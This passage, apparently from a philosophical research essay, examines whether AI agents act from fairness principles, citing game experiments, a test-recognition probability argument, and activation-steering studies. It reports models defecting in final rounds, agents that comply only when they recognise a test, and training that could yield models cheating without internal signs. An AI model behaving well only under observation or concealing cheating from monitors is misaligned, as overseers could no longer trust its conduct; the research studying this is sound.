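Gauthier's constrained maximiser does better than a prudent cheat only if others can recognise its disposition and will exclude cheats. Baum and colleagues say that trained policies meet neither condition, so his theory doesn't help them. This is too sweeping for the repeated games described earlier, where partners did punish greedy agents, though they could punish only what they saw. Baum and colleagues would rather have software outside the model make it impossible to violate norms that no gain should outweigh, much as the payment service does with B's five units.

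### Acting from a principle as robust conduct

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar approach the same difficulty through Rawls's requirement that people act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. They interpret this requirement by its role in Rawls's theory rather than by the agent's motives, which an observer can't see and a machine may not have. The problem with people who comply as a modus vivendi is that their compliance breaks down when circumstances change, regardless of how it feels to them. On this reading, an agent acts from a principle if it is disposed to follow it in all the circumstances it might face, including those where breaking it would benefit the agent.

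A machine could in principle have such a disposition. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that training might instil it, a written constitution might specify it, or software around the model might intercept actions that violate it. They don't think AI systems have the capacity yet, though they are impressed by how well the best models explain moral principles and apply them to new cases.

They include intercepting software, which exposes a difficulty. Nobody would call a cashier honest merely for not stealing from a till that the cashier can't open. But if robust conduct is all that matters, an agent with a built-in lock acts from the principle as much as any other agent does. One could reply that the cooperator is the whole system, including the lock. That may satisfy B, who only wants the five units. It fits less well with the rest of Rawls's account, in which a reasonable person also has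 to work out fair terms in cases that no lock was designed to handle.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also argue that we can't fairly demand proof of commitment from machines when people can't prove their own. Kant thought that experience could never show with complete certainty that a person had acted from duty alone, even in one case. People's motives are hidden from others and partly from themselves. Rawls simply assumed that citizens have a sense of justice.

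This answers someone who demands certainty, but it is a weaker answer to Baum et al., who say that we trust coworkers we can't observe partly because we can hold them to account later, and that a trained policy has no lasting interests that a sanction could affect. We also know roughly how human honesty varies, from long experience of other people and from being people ourselves, but nobody has comparable experience of a model released last month.

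An experimenter can put fresh copies of the same agent through the same situation thousands of times and change a single detail, which is impossible with a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar propose placing a system sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority in a democratic decision, to see whether its principles follow its interests. They acknowledge in a footnote that a sophisticated system might recognise the test, but they set aside this problem, which is central for Baum and colleagues. The two groups largely agree on how a committed agent would behave, but disagree about how much of that behaviour an experiment can reveal.

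### A test of fair disposition

Suppose an experimenter gives an agent the ten-unit job and asks it only to carry out the work and settle the money. Telling it to maximise its earnings would make the result harder to interpret, as it did in ContractSim. The experimenter then changes the job in six ways, and the table lists the explanation that each change rules out if the agent still offers fair terms and keeps them.

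| Change | Explanation that it removes |
|---|---|
| Swap the roles of A and B | The agent favours whichever standard suits its side |
| Vary bargaining power | It offers only what the other side can extract |
| Make a breach private | It fears retaliation or a bad name |
| Add a last round | It hopes for more business from this partner |
| Raise the stakes | The other side's share was too small to be worth taking |
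| Use an unfamiliar game | It repeats an answer from well-known experiments |

Swapping roles is the simplest change. An agent that demands seven units as A because it has another buyer should accept three when it plays B. But an agent that always proposes an even split passes this test without weighing anyone's claims. The experimenter can check for this by having B do most of the work, which should move a fair agent's offer away from five.

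Tests that vary bargaining power need more care. Some impartial standards, such as the Nash bargaining solution, give A more when it has another buyer, so a change in A's demand could reflect a sincere view of fairness. And if that buyer offered more than five units, even an A that believed in equal shares would have a good reason to walk away. A better test would vary something that hardly anyone thinks affects what the parties deserve, such as who makes the last offer.

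An experimenter makes a breach private by removing every way others could respond to it. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose such a test for groups of AI agents. They would remove the agents' power to reward or punish one another and see whether a shared pattern of behaviour disappears. If it does, social pressure was maintaining it. If it persists, the agents may have internalised a norm, or they may be reproducing a pattern that people maintained elsewhere and the models learned in training.

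*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) shows how a prompt could create the contrast. In one version of its prisoner's dilemma, the prompt warns that messages about an agent's conduct will stay on a public log for future partners to read. In the other, it says that other agents can't directly see the action and will receive no message about it. The experimenter still sees everything in the second version, and a model may guess this. Stressing secrecy could also make the model suspicious.

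### The last round

Several experimenters have used a known last round, which removes the hope of future cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87 per cent and stayed above 54 per cent through round nine, then never cooperated in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds.

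Gemini 3 Pro's collapse looks like prudence. Its written reasoning also changed, from frequent talk of trust and reputation to strategy and defection. An average over the first nine rounds would not have shown this. *M3-BENCH* (2026) describes a similar agent, which cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. It stayed friendly throughout but avoided any clear commitment about the final round. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent began to abandon restraint in the second-to-last round and made its most profitable move in the last.

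Claude's result is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but also says that they may simply not apply the reasoning that makes defection attractive at the end of the game. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking each model which move would earn it more, as Malenfant did in the experiments on costly helping. If a model correctly answers that defecting would earn more and still cooperates, that is better evidence that it values cooperation for its own sake.

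Another drawback of the prisoner's dilemma is that both players move at once, so an agent may defect in the last round because it expects its partner to defect. Rawls's reasonable person could do the same, since they have no duty to cooperate with someone who won't. The ten-unit job avoids this problem because B has already done the work when A decides whether to pay. ContractSim's final payment also avoided it. The partner also needs to behave identically across trials. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that models respond to a partner's reputation, strategy and even its avatar's facial expression, and that one model treated a sad expression after a defection as encouraging.

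### Larger stakes and stranger games

Raising the stakes tests directly whether a large enough gain can make an agent break a norm. If A pays B five units but keeps five thousand, it seems to follow the norm only up to some amount in between. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that models react to the numbers themselves, which complicates the obvious method of multiplying all the numbers. Five commercial models played 10,000 games of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in five languages, with the penalties multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory, this scaling leaves the game unchanged.

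Changing the factor substantially changed how much the models cooperated, often in opposite directions. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. So an A that keeps five thousand units may be reacting to a long number rather than a large temptation. The experimenter should therefore also express the same sum in different units, such as dollars and cents. If A's conduct changes with the units, the test provides little evidence of how much money it would take to tempt A.

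Offering an inducement to yield to pressure can also make models yield less, although the simplest account based on incentives predicts that they would yield more. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026), nine models estimated account balances on behalf of an auditor, and someone then disputed the estimate without giving any new evidence. In some messages, the client's finance chief added that the company would soon be recruiting and that the auditor would have a good chance "if this audit goes well". When the client offered this inducement, the models yielded less, and nearly all of them reported the matter to a more senior person.

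This counts against the idea that models just add up gains and penalties, but it falls well short of showing that they hold norms as constraints. The job was for the auditor, not the model, and the lure was so blatant that it may have warned the model to be careful. The accounting profession's ethics code treats a job offer as an inducement. It leaves auditors to judge whether to report a hint of an offer, as in this case, but a model trained on the code would still have a clue about which response was cautious.

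Unfamiliar games, such as a contract for sharing the output of two greenhouses, are meant to remove clues of this kind. But a model may fail one because it misunderstands the rules. In *Reading the Room* (2026), models entered unfamiliar communities where some behaviours mattered to the group and others were pointless quirks. Many models copied both. When copying the quirks was penalised, most models didn't become more selective. They also followed the real norms less and did worse at their tasks. Before concluding that an agent is unfair in a new game, an experimenter should check that the agent can say what the parties agreed and what each would receive.

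### How much a pass is worth

Changing one feature at a time helps to identify what an agent responds to, but each change leaves other prudent reasons to comply. A may still care about its reputation with other partners in a public last round, or worry that B will suspect a private breach early in a series. In the most demanding case, which combines the changes, A holds a large sum after its last deal with B and nobody in the story could ever find out whether A paid. The experimenter should also include a B that has cheated, to detect an agent that pays everyone, and an agreement to pay B seven units, to detect an agent that always passes on exactly half.

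An agent that passes all this could still be prudent if it suspects that the experimenter is watching. How much this matters depends on how often it recognises a test. Suppose an experimenter thinks A is equally likely to be committed or prudent. A committed A always pays, while a prudent A pays only when it recognises a test, which it does eight times in ten. A single payment then raises the chance that A is committed from 50 to only 56 per cent. Payment in ten independent tests raises it to about 90 per cent, because a prudent A would pay in all ten only 11 per cent of the time.

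If all ten tests share one giveaway, however, a prudent A will recognise all of them or none, and the figure stays at 56 per cent. If A recognises every test, no number of payments raises it above 50. Many varied tests are therefore much more informative than many copies of one. But the calculation depends on how often A recognises tests, and Baum and colleagues stress that no one can check this for a model that hides its recognition well. In an experiment they cite, the best model, given a test transcript and an ordinary one, could tell which was which about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Baum and colleagues expect models to get better at this as they become more capable.

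### Changing the agent from the inside

Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. As a language model processes and generates text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can search these for a pattern that goes with a trait, then use activation steering, which means adding or subtracting that pattern while the model runs.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, applied it to the ultimatum game. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, played the responder and accepted or refused offers out of 100 tokens. The researchers recorded its activations at layer 48 of 80 and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict its choices from them. The probe gives each activation h a score

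w · h + b,

where w is a direction in the space of activations and b is a constant. To steer the model, they replaced h with h + λŵ, where ŵ is the same direction scaled to length 1 and λ sets how hard they push. By adjusting λ, they moved the smallest offer that the model would usually accept across a range from about 30 to 60 tokens.

They describe the trait as altruism, labelling acceptance as high altruism and refusal as low. The label is doubtful because a responder who cares only about tokens accepts every offer, so accepting 30 could be altruistic, selfish or just tolerant. Refusing 30 costs the responder tokens and may express a demand for fair treatment. But a model with a threshold of 60 usually refuses even an equal split. Envy in Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain that, however strong it is, because neither player has less than the other. The direction may partly encode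 a readiness to say yes. Prompts also worked nearly as well in this game. When Fan and colleagues varied how many of the prompt's worked examples, which included reasoning, ended in acceptance, the threshold moved between roughly 10 and 40 tokens.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, provide better evidence of something general. They compared a smaller Llama model's activations in the dictator game under prompts that described the model as generous or as selfish. They built one steering direction from the difference, then tested it without either description. In a trust game, where an investor hands money to a partner who may return some, the unsteered model invested 16.4 per cent of its money. Steering towards generosity raised this to 43.2 per cent, and steering towards selfishness cut it to 2.8 per cent. Offers in the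 ultimatum game and contributions in the public goods game also moved in the expected directions. Answers to three numerical puzzles with no social content hardly changed, so the steering wasn't simply pushing all numbers up.

A single internal pattern can therefore influence conduct in several games, which is some evidence that the model hasn't just memorised an answer for each. But the pattern came from instructions to play a generous or a selfish character, and being generous is different from being fair. *IDEEA* (2026) makes finer distinctions, steering models in the dictator game towards equal payoffs, their own payoff, the total payoff or an advantage over the other player. None of these goals covers keeping an agreement. Strong steering is also imprecise. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering a model strongly away from altruism made it offer more in the dictator and ultimatum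 games, and its stated reasons sometimes stopped matching its choices.

The most useful experiment would combine steering with the private breach. Researchers would look for one pattern that represents A's debt to B and another that represents the chance of discovery. If A kept paying when they suppressed the discovery pattern but stopped when they suppressed the debt pattern, the debt would appear to be causing the payments. That would come closer to showing that A acts from a principle than any record of payments could. Steering experiments so far show that researchers can change a model's generosity, but not what normally causes it to pay.

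Baum and colleagues doubt that even this would be enough. A probe trained on observed choices, like the one Fan and colleagues used, detects what correlates with good conduct under observation and may miss whatever would govern the agent's conduct in private. Researchers can check their tools on models in which they have planted a hidden tendency to cheat, but a tendency that arose by itself might look different inside. And if developers penalise a suspicious pattern during training, they may produce models that cheat without showing it. Researchers who want to use internal evidence to judge an agent therefore have a reason not to use that evidence in training it.
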